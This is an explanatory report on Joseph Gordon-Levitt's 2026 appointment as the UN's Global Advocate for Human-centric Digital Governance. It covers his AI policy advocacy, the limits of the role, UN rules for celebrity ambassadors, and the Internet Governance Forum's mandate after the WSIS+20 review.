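# Joseph Gordon-Levitt as UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance

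## Who did the UN appoint, to what role, and how did it come about?

Joseph Gordon-Levitt is an American actor and filmmaker known for the television comedy *3rd Rock from the Sun* and films such as *500 Days of Summer* and *Inception*. Since February 2026 he has been the United Nations' first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance, an unpaid role the UN created that year. The UN uses "human-centric digital governance" to mean rules and practices that make digital technology serve people's rights and welfare.

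The United Nations (2026) announced the appointment in a press release on 17 March. The stated purpose was to help the public better understand how digital technology affects their daily lives, rights and opportunities. Gordon-Levitt would explain in familiar terms the policy debates that few outsiders follow. He would also draw attention to communities that those debates tend to leave out, especially in developing countries, where digital change is fast but uneven.

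Li Junhua, the UN Under-Secretary-General for Economic and Social Affairs, said in the release that the Global Advocate would "help connect global digital policy discussions with everyday experience". Gordon-Levitt's own statement was more critical of the industry. He said that talk about technology can be "pretty money-centric", particularly with so much capital flowing into AI, and that he had found the people around the UN's internet forum a welcome change. He thinks the technology can do a great deal of good, but "we need to complement profit incentives with human-centric incentives".

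### The forum and the agreements around it

The role belongs to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an open forum on internet and digital policy that the UN Secretary-General convenes every year. UN officials call it "multistakeholder" because governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts all take part. Participants discuss issues and make recommendations, but they make no binding decisions. Kurtis Lindqvist, who heads the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses (ICANN), described the forum at its 2025 meeting as "an open space for dialogue, not negotiation", according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025* (2025). Li told the same audience that the forum had inspired 176 national, regional and other local offshoots. The UN wants Gordon-Levitt to do much of his outreach through these offshoots.

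Li's department, the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), works on development and provides the IGF's secretariat. The forum came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which governments held in two stages, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, to agree on what they wanted from the spread of the internet. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly reviewed the two decades since then, in a process called WSIS+20, and replaced the forum's temporary mandates with a permanent one.

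UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI, in September 2024. In it they recognised the IGF as the main multistakeholder venue for internet governance, as Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the 2025 forum. The UN presents the Global Advocate as the public-facing companion to the forum, the summit process and the compact.

### From acting to AI policy

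Gordon-Levitt, who was 45 at the time of the announcement, grew up in Los Angeles and has acted since early childhood. He played the teenage Tommy Solomon in *3rd Rock from the Sun* from 1996 to 2001. He enrolled at Columbia University in 2000 and left in 2004 to return to acting. Several of his later projects deal with technology. In a 2016 film he played Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In the 2022 series *Super Pumped* he played Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber. *Don Jon* (2013), the first feature he wrote and directed, is about a man addicted to online pornography.

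His experience of running a technology business comes from HitRecord, an online platform that he started in 2010, after a slow stretch in his acting career, because he wanted to make things and nobody was hiring him to. People on the platform contribute to shared projects, which come out as short films, books, television programmes and so on. For *Hong Kong Never Sleeps*, a short film of November 2020, he began collecting photographs and video from people in Hong Kong that August, some of it on the protests there, and recruited actors in October to provide the voices. HitRecord has taken in $6.4 million of venture capital and won two Emmys for interactive programmes. (In its biography of him the United Nations lists Gordon-Levitt as a co-founder; the IGF introduced him in Norway as the founder.)

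His public writing on AI goes back at least to July 2023, when Hollywood's actors were on strike, partly over AI. That month he published an op-ed in *The Washington Post*, which the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Joseph Gordon-Levitt* lists under the title "If artificial intelligence uses your work, it should pay you". He wanted everyone whose work trains an AI model to receive something like residuals, the payments that actors, writers and directors get when a production they worked on keeps earning money. His concern extended beyond film, and the passages in Next Gen News Network's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt* (2023) include doctors and engineers among those whose jobs he thought were at risk. Fox News reported at the time that he asked lawmakers for a new intellectual property law to achieve this kind of payment.

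He gave his reasons on the television programme *Morning Joe* the same week. According to TheWrap, he said that AI had fascinated him for years, and that as it grew more powerful he had come to worry about his industry. He said he worried less about his own livelihood than about the camera operators and sound mixers he works with, who are "like family to me".

He went on to write more op-eds, including one for *TIME* with the actor Mark Ruffalo that criticised Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a California AI bill, according to his biography in RadicalxChange's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*. He also spoke at the Plurality Summit in Taiwan in support of Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and in early 2025 he began a newsletter, *Joe's Journal*. By the time the UN first invited him, he had been arguing publicly about AI for about two years, nearly always to Americans.

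### Norway, June 2025

The IGF held its twentieth annual meeting in Lillestrøm, outside Oslo, from 23 to 27 June 2025. Digital Watch's *Closing Ceremony* (2025) counts 3,344 delegates on site, more than 6,000 online and 262 sessions. Gordon-Levitt took part in at least three of those sessions over two days.

He first appeared in the opening session on the morning of 24 June, alongside speakers including the president of Mauritius, a vice-president of the European Commission and a policy executive from TikTok. Each speaker had four minutes. Gordon-Levitt told the audience that he had never been to a UN function before and that he was "pretty excited about it".

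He then argued for regulation. AI could solve large problems, spread knowledge and create beauty, he said, but it could also concentrate power and degrade humanity. To get the benefits without the harms, societies would have to agree on values, write rules and build ways to enforce them. Powerful people in his own country disagreed. He pointed to a bill then before Congress that would have stopped states from passing new AI laws for ten years, and he described the thinking behind it as trust in a few private companies that answer only to their shareholders.

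He cited social media as evidence against that approach. He argued that governments had mostly left the platforms alone for twenty years, that this had led to some good but also serious damage, and that earlier rules might have prevented some of the damage. This argument by analogy depends on how much of the harm was real and how much of it rules would have stopped. He gave no figures for either, which is perhaps reasonable in four minutes.

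Near the end he introduced the idea he had come to promote, that "your digital self" should belong to you. People should own the writing, voices, connections and ideas that they put into the world as data, and should share in any money made from them. (The official captions and the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening Ceremony* (2025) both have "digital Stealth".) He said that the market would not uphold this principle on its own, and that some of the biggest AI companies were lobbying against it. He promised to discuss it in more depth later.

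He returned to the same hall at 12:40 that day, according to the schedule of the Internet Governance Forum (2025), for a fireside chat with Chinasa T. Okolo, a researcher on AI governance. The recording, UN Web TV's *Fireside Chat with Joseph Gordon-Levitt* (2025), runs for just over half an hour. The organisers billed it as a conversation about generative AI's effect on artists and the future of creative work, with questions on content ownership, regulation, and the part the forum's mix of governments, companies and civil society could play. The session was much longer than the four minutes he spent on AI policy at large, which fits the reason the UN later gave for valuing his presence in Norway, that he had brought a film industry perspective rarely heard at the forum.

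The following morning he joined a panel on AI and the future of work, with speakers including Sandro Gianella of OpenAI, Chris Yiu of Meta, and officials from the US State Department and the European Commission. According to Digital Watch's session report, *High Level Session 3* (2025), he called it a sleight of hand to credit AI with generating economic value, since models have no value without the human work that went into them. "With respect, Meta cannot prioritise what's good for the world," he said, because a for-profit company has to put its shareholders first. He also rejected the idea that rules and innovation are opposites, and asked for public-private partnership with rules attached.

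Li Junhua, who would welcome Gordon-Levitt's appointment nine months later, spoke at two of Gordon-Levitt's three sessions. He spoke at the opening ceremony and gave opening remarks at that panel the next day. Anyone at UN DESA interested in Gordon-Levitt's views on the technology industry had heard them or could look them up.

### New York, December 2025

In September 2025 *The New York Times* published an opinion video in which Gordon-Levitt attacked Meta over chatbots that talk to children. In December he helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, an advisory council that calls for "responsible, human-centered innovation". The actor Natasha Lyonne and the director Daniel Kwan were among the other founders.

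That same month, before he held any UN role, he addressed the UN General Assembly in New York at the WSIS+20 review. According to the UN's March press release, he urged member states to take "a more proactive approach to digital governance", which was close to what he had told the audience in Norway. In a second article on the appointment, the UN replaced "proactive" with the vaguer "forward-looking".

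He also gave an interview on the sidelines, which UN News released on 18 December as *A human digital future* (2025). In it, he said he was inspired by people who work to improve the world and not only for profit, a theme he returned to in his statement the following March.

*In praise of the United Nations*, his account of the visit for HITRECORD, is his fullest statement of what he thinks of the institution he was about to represent in public. He had posted a video of his speech, and the essay replies to a number of commenters who did not trust the UN, though others were encouraging. He granted that the UN has flaws, perhaps even deep ones, and that it is debatable whether it does a good job. But he thought its aims of world peace and universal human rights were extremely difficult, and he saw no better chance of bringing the world together. Walking the halls of the headquarters had also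 moved him. The essay shows that he was new to the UN, since it describes WSIS as an annual UN event, when the meeting he spoke at was a review held once a decade.

### OpenAI, effective altruism and other ties

In 2014 Gordon-Levitt married Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2018. In November 2023 she and three other directors voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and McCauley left the board.

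Gordon-Levitt disclosed the link himself in a newsletter post about AI in early 2025, according to Celebitchy's *AI companies are saying ‘we don’t have to pay you’*. The celebrity gossip site says McCauley used to work for OpenAI, but she was a board member. The UN did not mention her in its press release or its biography of him.

He has also expressed support for effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them count advanced AI among the most serious risks to humanity. Gordon-Levitt spoke at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco in 2017. As of December 2023, McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, a federation of effective altruist organisations.

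The evidence does not support the idea that his campaigning continues a boardroom dispute or carries a movement's agenda into the UN. His *Washington Post* op-ed appeared about four months before the vote on Altman, while McCauley was still an OpenAI director, and it criticized how the whole industry gets its training data. He said then that he was concerned for film crews. Pay for training data is also a different issue from the catastrophic risks that preoccupy many effective altruists, although the California bill he defended with Ruffalo is closer to those risks.

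His professional interests are clearer, since he is an actor, a writer and the owner of a media company, and people in all three positions would gain if AI companies had to pay for what they train on. He is also due to direct a thriller about AI for T-Street, the production company of Rian Johnson and Ram Bergman. The UN's biography of him mentions the film alongside the op-eds.

After the appointment, a leaked document that came to light in June 2026 listed Gordon-Levitt among the guests at an invitation-only event run by Dialog, an organisation backed by the technology investor Peter Thiel. Gordon-Levitt said that he had never met or dealt with Thiel, and that the people at the event held a wide range of views.

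### How the UN chose him

Neither the press release nor the Internet Governance Forum's page on the role, *UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance*, covers who proposed Gordon-Levitt, what the criteria were, or whether the UN considered anyone else. It is also unclear whether the idea of having a Global Advocate came before the idea of appointing him.

UN sources differ on who appointed Gordon-Levitt. In its press release, the UN attributed the designation to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The forum's page credits UN DESA at the top and the forum itself further down, and a short IGF notice headed *Meet Our New Global Advocate!* also names UN DESA. Since the department runs the forum's secretariat, the discrepancy may just be loose drafting. But it leaves unclear whether UN officials alone made the choice or whether the forum's two advisory bodies, the Multistakeholder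 Advisory Group and the Leadership Panel, had a say. The panel then included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Neither the press release nor the forum's page credits Guterres with the decision.

Gordon-Levitt's term began in February 2026, at most eight months after his first UN function. A copy of his Global Advocate biography on the United Nations (2026) site is dated 24 February, three weeks before the announcement. The most likely explanation is that officials heard a famous and fluent speaker at their own conference, invited him to a larger event in New York, and then gave him a title. This explanation is inferred from the order of events, and the UN has confirmed only the events themselves.

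He kept campaigning before the UN publicly introduced him as its advocate, and was lobbying for a specific change to a member state's law. In February, the month his term began, he stood beside bereaved parents at a news conference in Washington and urged Congress to repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, Combs reported in *UN appoints actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt to new AI and tech role*.

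## What can a Global Advocate do, and what can he not do?

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) publishes the terms of the role as ten questions and answers, most of which describe publicity work. Gordon-Levitt is to explain digital policy to outsiders, speak at IGF and other UN events, and do outreach through the forum's national, regional and youth offshoots. He is also to publicise the groups that work between annual meetings, which the IGF calls policy networks and best practice forums. The terms do not mention lobbying national legislatures.

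His unpaid term lasts two years, so it ends in early 2028. The IGF gives no details about travel costs or a possible second term. He may raise money only with UN authorisation and under UN financial rules. Anyone who wants to invite him to an event or propose a project must go through the IGF secretariat, so UN officials have some say over what he does as Global Advocate. The terms do not cover invitations he accepts as a private citizen.

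The Global Advocate has no part in making policy. The IGF describes the role as outreach and advocacy, in which he supports UN priorities while respecting the organisation's impartiality and independence. One of the ten questions is whether he represents the United Nations or makes policy. The IGF answers "No", but its explanation deals only with policy. He has a UN title and the job of promoting the UN's work, so it is harder to see how he does not represent it in any sense. Presumably the IGF means that he cannot speak on the UN's behalf or commit it to anything, but an audience that knows him as the UN's advocate may miss that distinction.

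Gordon-Levitt has almost no formal power in this role. The forum makes no binding decisions, and the role gives him no special authority over its recommendations. He gets a title, a reason to be at UN meetings, and a secretariat that handles requests for him.

The terms are also unclear in places. The IGF expects him to take part in "a minimum number of activities each year" but does not give the number. It dates "the programme" to 1997, although the UN created this role in 2026. It also does not make clear whether UN DESA or the IGF itself designated him. According to another United Nations article, the IGF, as "part of" UN DESA, made the designation.

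### Messengers, ambassadors and advocates

The 1997 date refers to a different and more prestigious role, Messenger of Peace, which Kofi Annan created that year as Secretary-General. Messengers publicise the work of the UN as a whole, and the UN calls the title the highest honour a Secretary-General can give a global citizen. The UN counts thirteen Messengers, though that number may still include the primatologist Jane Goodall, who died in October 2025.

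The role of Goodwill Ambassador is much older. The UN children's fund, UNICEF, started it in 1954 with the actor Danny Kaye, and the UN refugee agency followed in the early 1980s. Each ambassador works for one part of the UN. The head of that body chooses the ambassador and the Secretary-General then endorses the choice, although agencies can name national ambassadors less formally.

The UN also has a looser category of "Advocates", whom it recruits for particular campaigns. Either the Secretary-General or the head of another UN body can appoint them. The best known are the advocates for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the targets governments set in 2015 for 2030. Guterres named 17 in one round, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints New Sustainable Development Goals Advocates*. The president of Ghana and the prime minister of Norway were co-chairs, and the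 other members included the queen of the Belgians and the founder of Alibaba. In July 2026 Guterres made Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, co-chair alongside Mia Mottley of Barbados, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *UN Secretary-General António Guterres announces Prime Minister of Spain as new Co-Chair* (2026).

| Role | Who appoints | Term | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger of Peace | The Secretary-General | Two years at first, renewable | The Secretary-General's highest honour for an individual |
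| Goodwill Ambassador | The head of a UN agency, fund or programme, with the Secretary-General's endorsement | Two years, renewable | Tied to one UN body; can be global, regional or national |
| SDG Advocate | The Secretary-General | No fixed term in the announcement | Members include serving heads of government |
| Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance | UN DESA or the IGF, depending on the UN source | Two years from February 2026 | Tied to one forum |

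By this comparison, Gordon-Levitt holds one of the more modest titles, but his lack of formal power is normal. Dodds (2026), in *New Co-Chairs of the UN SDG Advocates*, points out that even the SDG Advocates, some of whom lead countries, do not negotiate agreements or allocate funding.

The UN had already used the title "Global Advocate" before giving it to Gordon-Levitt. It designated Maryam Bukar Hassan a Global Advocate for Peace in July 2025. The IGF calls Gordon-Levitt's role "the first of its kind at the UN", which is true only of its subject. The UN's *Advocates* page features both of them, along with the physicist Brian Cox, UN Champion for Space.

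### The first rules and the 2006 review

For nearly fifty years the UN had no common rules for such roles. Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued the first set in April 2003, in a memo to his senior managers. The United Nations' *Guidelines for Designation of Goodwill Ambassadors and Messengers of Peace* (2003) covered the Secretariat, the UN's central administration, and the separately funded bodies such as UNICEF. An annex listed eleven offices that could name Goodwill Ambassadors. The head of each office had to tell the Secretary-General at least four weeks before announcing a name, explain the choice and confirm that they had checked the person's suitability.

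Ambassadors under these rules are volunteers with no UN post and no salary, though the UN may pay them a symbolic dollar a year. When travelling for the UN, they are "experts on mission", a status under the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities. They get a certificate that helps with border formalities, but not normally a UN passport.

Three years later the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates UN organisations, asked whether the system was working. It sent questionnaires to 27 organisations and interviewed officials at 14. Its report, *Goodwill Ambassadors in the United Nations System* (Fall and Tang, 2006), counted more than 400 celebrity representatives. UNICEF alone had 234, most of them national ambassadors. The representatives held some 15 titles, including Champions of Sport, Youth Emissaries and Ambassadors against Hunger, and the inspectors thought the variety confused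 the public and the press.

Many of the 400 did very little. At three organisations with long lists of international ambassadors (UNESCO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme), the inspectors found "only a handful of genuinely involved personalities". Some celebrities were too busy, and others used the title to improve their own image. Most organisations renewed the two-year terms without checking whether the person had done anything, and the inspectors found very few dismissals.

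Officials also had little idea what the programmes achieved. Most organisations used no indicators to measure results, and the staff in charge argued that the effects of raising awareness were hard to measure. Money was easier to count. The Food and Agriculture Organization's TeleFood events, in which its ambassadors took part, brought in about $1.7 million a year for small rural projects. (Whether celebrity advocates change opinion or policy is a separate question, with its own research.)

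The inspectors preferred the approach of the UN refugee agency, which had only five ambassadors. The agency offered the title only after a celebrity had shown commitment to refugees and an ability to work well with its staff, and it expected ambassadors to pay their own expenses. It also drew up a yearly plan with each ambassador and reviewed the results before making the next one.

Fall and Tang's eleven recommendations included fewer ambassadors, a single title for nearly all of them, an evaluation before each renewal and a usual limit of ten years. They also asked agencies to stop appointing active politicians and politicians' spouses.

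### The 2009 guidelines

The UN issued stricter guidelines in September 2009, which the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reproduces in its manual on ambassadors. Several of the changes match what the inspectors had asked for. Ambassadors could normally serve no more than three consecutive two-year terms. The UN's head of communications, who had no power to object under the 2003 rules, had to endorse each choice on the Secretary-General's behalf. The guidelines allowed only the titles "Messenger of Peace" and "Goodwill Ambassador", and specified that "No other title shall be used".

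The guidelines also set a minimum of three activities or events a year. Gordon-Levitt's terms mention a minimum but don't specify it, probably because whoever drafted them worked from the guidelines and left out the figure. The IGF's wording follows the guidelines closely elsewhere, including the UN's "tradition of enlisting the volunteer services" of prominent people and the condition that fundraising happen "where authorized".

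The rules on conduct barely changed between the two versions. Ambassadors must respect the UN's impartiality and independence, and avoid conduct that would reflect badly on it or activities incompatible with its purposes and principles. They must also use good judgement in their UN work and get guidance on specific activities from the office that appointed them. Of these rules, the IGF's published terms for Gordon-Levitt include only the requirement to respect the UN's impartiality and independence.

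The head of the appointing office must end the arrangement if the ambassador cannot or will not do the job, or does something incompatible with the role or with UN principles. The head must also end it if doing so "is in the interest of the Organization", a condition broad enough to cover almost anything. The guidelines do not provide for a hearing or an appeal. The IGF does not discuss termination in the ten questions and answers on Gordon-Levitt's role.

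Some ambassadors have faced a further restriction. Under UNODC's sample terms for the actor Christopher Kennedy Lawford, who was to campaign on drug treatment, any policy statement he made had to be in line with UN policy "as determined by its Member States". The IGF has published no equivalent for Gordon-Levitt. Such a rule would be awkward for him, because he argues for specific laws that UN member states have never endorsed. Whether his conduct fits even the looser published terms depends on what he has done since his appointment.

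### Do the guidelines apply to him?

The guidelines cover Messengers of Peace and Goodwill Ambassadors. Gordon-Levitt is neither, so the guidelines, read literally, do not apply to him.

One could also argue that the 2009 guidelines apply and rule out his title. UNODC treats them as binding on the whole Secretariat, which includes UN DESA. But UN DESA is not among the eleven bodies that could name ambassadors in 2003, or the fifteen listed in the 2021 policy of the UN's reproductive health agency, UNFPA (2021). If the department could not appoint a Goodwill Ambassador, and no other title was allowed, it had no authority to create a Global Advocate.

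UN practice counts heavily against this second reading. The organisation has an official web page for its advocates and has continued to create titles for them, some with the Secretary-General's direct involvement. The ban on other titles is plainly no longer enforced, and may never have been. The number of title-holders also rose at UNESCO. Fall and Tang listed 110 people and groups under its various titles in 2006, and by 2013 it had more than 130, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Enhancing and harmonising the strategic management of UNESCO's Goodwill Ambassador Programme* (2013).

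UNFPA offers the clearest example of how a UN body handles titles below ambassador. It can make a social media influencer a "UNFPA Advocate" with a shorter contract than an ambassador signs, and without asking the Secretary-General. But it still vets its advocates, limits them to renewable two-year terms, and can drop them at once for conduct incompatible with UN principles.

Something similar probably holds for Gordon-Levitt. The guidelines are instructions to UN managers, and a celebrity is bound mainly by what he or she signs. An ambassador signs a letter of designation with terms of reference attached. If Gordon-Levitt signed a similar letter, its contents matter more than the ten questions and answers, and it may well include the full conduct and termination rules. The IGF's page on the role does not reproduce one.

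A lesser title can also let an organisation avoid the checks. One organisation admitted to Fall and Tang that it had adopted a different title to avoid giving the Secretary-General four weeks' notice. There is no evidence that UN DESA intended this. Its choice of Gordon-Levitt resembles the refugee agency's cautious method in one respect, because he had spoken at UN meetings in Norway and New York before he got a title.

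### Wonder Woman and Robert Mugabe

The checks exist because a bad choice can embarrass the UN very quickly. On 21 October 2016, the UN made the comic-book heroine Wonder Woman its honorary ambassador for the empowerment of women and girls. *UN drops Wonder Woman as honorary ambassador* (Olney, 2016) reports that Cristina Gallach, the UN's head of public information, announced the designation. Under the 2009 guidelines, her department was responsible for policy on these titles across the UN. "Honorary ambassador" was not one of the two titles it was supposed to allow, and a fictional character can hardly meet the requirement to be a person of integrity.

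Some UN staff held a silent protest during the ceremony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wonder Woman’s tenure as U.N. ambassador comes to an end* (2016). Nearly 45,000 people signed a petition objecting to Wonder Woman's "overtly sexualized image" and asking why the UN had not found a real woman. The timing made things worse, since the UN had passed over seven female candidates for Secretary-General only weeks before.

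Critics also disliked the commercial promotion. DC Comics, which owns Wonder Woman, was promoting her 75th anniversary and a forthcoming film, and the film's star appeared at the UN event. UN rules on free services from companies already barred the organization from promoting a donor's products when thanking the donor. Gordon-Levitt's planned thriller about AI raises a much milder form of this problem, because the film is his own work and the UN is not a partner in it.

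Wonder Woman's UN role ended on 16 December, after eight weeks. UN officials gave inconsistent accounts of why, as NPR's *Wonder Woman's U.N. Job Comes To An End* (2016) shows. In October, one official told NPR that the company had "committed to a year". In December, another said that the UN's part was always going to finish that month, and that he considered the campaign a success. The end date became public only because a Reuters reporter asked.

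Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), named Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, a goodwill ambassador at a conference in Uruguay on 18 October 2017. He withdrew the appointment four days later. Mugabe was to help fight non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, in Africa. Britain, Canada and the United States, all important donors to the WHO, condemned the choice, as did health campaigners. They said Zimbabwe's health system had collapsed under his 37-year authoritarian rule, according to the Oman Observer's *WHO chief rescinds Mugabe ambassador role* (2017).

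Tedros withdrew the appointment on 22 October. In his statement, reproduced in the World Heart Federation's *WHO Director-General rescinds Goodwill Ambassador appointment* (2017), he said he had listened to the critics, consulted Zimbabwe's government and concluded that withdrawing the appointment was in the WHO's best interests. This reason is nearly the same as the broadest ground for dismissal in the guidelines.

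The WHO could have avoided the episode by following the inspectors' 2006 advice not to appoint active politicians. The 2009 guidelines did not include that advice. UNFPA has since added a ban on holders of political office to its own policy.

Tedros could act quickly because he had made the appointment himself and nobody doubted that he could revoke it. It is less clear who could revoke Gordon-Levitt's, because UN officials have not given a consistent answer on who designated him. The guidelines leave the decision to the head of the appointing office, in his case most likely Li Junhua of UN DESA.

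## What does human-centric digital governance mean, and what power does the Internet Governance Forum have over it?

"Human-centric digital governance", the phrase in Gordon-Levitt's title, has no legal definition. UN member states have used versions of it since 2003, mostly in non-binding texts, and they disagree about what it requires of governments and companies. They can debate this at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which has no power to settle it.

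### The phrase in three UN texts

At the first stage of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), in Geneva in 2003, governments set out a vision of a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society in which everyone could create, use and share knowledge. The main worry then was access, since even in 2005 only about 15 per cent of the world's people used the internet. Their declaration was political and did not legally bind governments.

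In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states promised a "responsible, accountable, transparent and human-centric approach" to new technologies. By then, AI had raised a different worry about whether people would stay in control of the technology they already had. The compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, so it too is a set of political promises. Its most concrete commitments were for the UN itself to set up two new bodies on AI and a working group on data.

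The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded the WSIS+20 review, uses both "people-centred" and "human-centric" but defines neither. Member states reaffirmed the "people-centred" vision in the first paragraph. Twelve paragraphs later, they stressed "applying a human-centric approach throughout the life cycle of digital technologies". The second phrase immediately follows a passage on the risks of new technology and the need for human oversight, so it probably means that people should supervise technology and judge it by its effects on human rights and development.

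The verbs member states chose show how much they were willing to take on. They "commit" to safeguards against human rights abuses online, including oversight and remedies for victims. They only "call upon" companies to respect human rights and to apply the UN's guiding principles on business, which are voluntary. They "decide" that the IGF shall be permanent, an instruction to the UN that requires very little of governments.

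The legal duties that the outcome document touches on come from treaties it cites, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. These treaties already bound the countries that had ratified them. The United States, home to most of the companies that Gordon-Levitt criticises, has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

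Gordon-Levitt's own causes are hard to find in the text. None of the paragraphs on children, human rights or AI mentions engagement-maximising algorithms or payment for training data. Member states noted that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires action on concentrated market power, which is close to his complaint about the industry. But they also encouraged wider access to "open training data" for developing countries. That is in tension with his view that people should own their data and get a share of what it earns, although a scheme could in principle accommodate both.

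### How delegates read it

Member states reached agreement late. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, describes delegations challenging several dozen paragraphs and then, a few days before the deadline, a compromise fourth draft as well. The President of the General Assembly had to step in. The Assembly adopted the final text on 17 December 2025 by consensus, without a vote. (The summary in Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025) links a vote of 176 in favour to the review. The automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Генеральная Ассамблея* (2025) makes clear that this vote was on a resolution about disability rights.)

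Speakers in the debate that morning agreed that technology should serve people but disagreed about what was preventing it. Cuba's delegate said that the digital gap between rich and poor countries was "not accidental" and blamed an "unjust and undemocratic international economic order". The delegate said that the main obstacle for Cuba was the US embargo, which kept the country from buying technology and raising finance. On this view, putting people first means transferring technology to poor countries without conditions and lending to them on easy terms. The outcome document partly reflects Cuba's complaint. In it, member states urge one another not to impose unilateral economic measures that violate international law and hold back development, but they do not name the embargo.

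Brazil's delegate was more concerned with platforms, blaming them for eroding trustworthy information and polarising public debate. The delegate said that states had "legitimate authority to regulate and enforce rules" online, and that what is illegal offline must also be illegal online. This principle justifies state power over platforms and users. The outcome document has a similar principle, that people's offline rights must be protected online, but it can also limit what a state does to its citizens.

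Brazil also complained that the text did not address how AI weakens labour rights, despite efforts by the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries. The complaint is fair, if a little overstated. Member states acknowledged that AI may displace some jobs and said they were determined to see technology "complement and augment human labour", but they mentioned no rights that a displaced worker could use.

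The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network that works in more than 70 countries, welcomed the attention to human rights but regretted the weak provisions on financing. Its representative called financing "a critical and non-negotiable component" of the vision. The network also questioned the UN's preferred measure of progress, the share of people who use the internet, which is now 74 per cent. That figure includes anyone who has been online at least once in three months, so a farmer who buys a small data bundle a few times a year counts the same as someone on Wall Street who is always connected.

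Microsoft and Meta talked mostly about process, and neither proposed a new obligation for itself. Microsoft's representative called the internet a global public good, argued that governing it should therefore remain a "shared responsibility", and asked for predictable policy that encourages innovation and investment. (Digital Watch's summary wrongly attributes the line about shared responsibility to Meta.) Sharing responsibility can leave it unclear who answers for a particular harm. Meta's representative praised the IGF for hearing everyone "on an equal footing", warned against duplicated effort, and hoped the UN's new AI bodies would "drive AI adoption around the world".

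Gordon-Levitt, who spoke at the same session for HitRecord, was closer to Brazil's position than to the companies' because he wanted governments to intervene more. Costa Rica went further than both, asking for legal frameworks "with binding force".

Governments with very different records on rights online used the phrase. Austria's delegate wanted digital change to follow "a human centric and a human rights based approach". China's delegate listed a "people-centered approach" among the five tenets of President Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative, which also include the sovereign equality of states. People can therefore use the phrase to argue either for limiting governments or for leaving them alone.

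The sharpest disagreement was over whether the UN should be involved at all. Ermert reports in *Internet Governance* that the US delegation requested most of the deletions, on subjects such as climate change, gender equality and inclusion, and that Washington would prefer the UN to stay out of digital policy altogether. Russia wanted more authority for the UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, but objected to a mention of the UN's human rights chief. The United States, Argentina, Israel and the Group of 77 distanced themselves from parts of the text they had just allowed to pass.

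### How the forum works

Governments created the IGF at the second stage of the summit, in Tunis in 2005, after failing to agree on who should control the internet's central resources. The United States then had a special supervisory role over domain names, which many other governments wanted to end. Both sides could accept a forum for discussion.

The Tunis Agenda, the agreement from that meeting, defines internet governance as the work that governments, companies and civil society do, "in their respective roles", to develop the shared principles, rules and programmes that shape the internet. It does not specify those roles, and people have argued about them ever since.

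The same agreement contains the forum's mandate. The IGF uses the Tunis wording to describe itself as a "multilateral, multistakeholder, democratic and transparent" platform. Its first task is to discuss internet public policy, and it may also identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate", make recommendations. Governments created the forum on the condition that it would be a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process" with no oversight function.

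Planning for each annual meeting takes most of a year. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which had 40 members in the 2025 cycle, designs the programme. The Leadership Panel advises on strategy and tries to raise the forum's profile. According to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026), the advisory group and its working groups met more than twenty times before the Norway meeting. The forum's networks held over 100 other open meetings online.

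The secretariat then condenses the session reports into "messages" named after the host city. The Lillestrøm messages covered subjects from AI to the environment. Nobody votes on the messages and governments do not sign them, so governments that attend take on no new obligations.

For most of the year, the forum works mainly through about 176 local offshoots, which organise themselves and set their own agendas. Germany and Europe as a whole each have one, and Italy set up a national committee in 2023. The Leadership Panel told the General Assembly that these groups were the forum's most important way to reach underrepresented communities. They may also suit Gordon-Levitt's outreach better than the annual meeting, where most of the audience already follows digital policy.

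### A permanent forum with temporary money

Until 2025, governments had to renew the forum's mandate every few years. They did so in 2010 and 2015, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* recounts. Making the forum permanent was one of the few changes that almost everyone could support at the WSIS+20 review.

In June 2025 Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society group, found that Australia had suggested renaming the forum the "Digital Governance Forum" and greatly expanding its secretariat, while Switzerland had proposed a permanent helpdesk. Member states adopted neither the new name nor the helpdesk. They asked the forum to bring in more participants from developing countries and to set up a dialogue among governments that others could join. They also made a mild request that UN bodies take the forum's conclusions "into account".

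The permanent mandate did not come with a budget. Member states promised "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures" in the outcome document, but Ermert reported at the time that nobody had settled how much the UN would pay from its own funds. The forum has always depended on donors. A representative of the Internet and Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on cross-border legal problems online, told the General Assembly that funding problems had plagued the forum almost since it began. The representative said that donors hesitate because the forum's future is unclear, and that the forum cannot improve without money.

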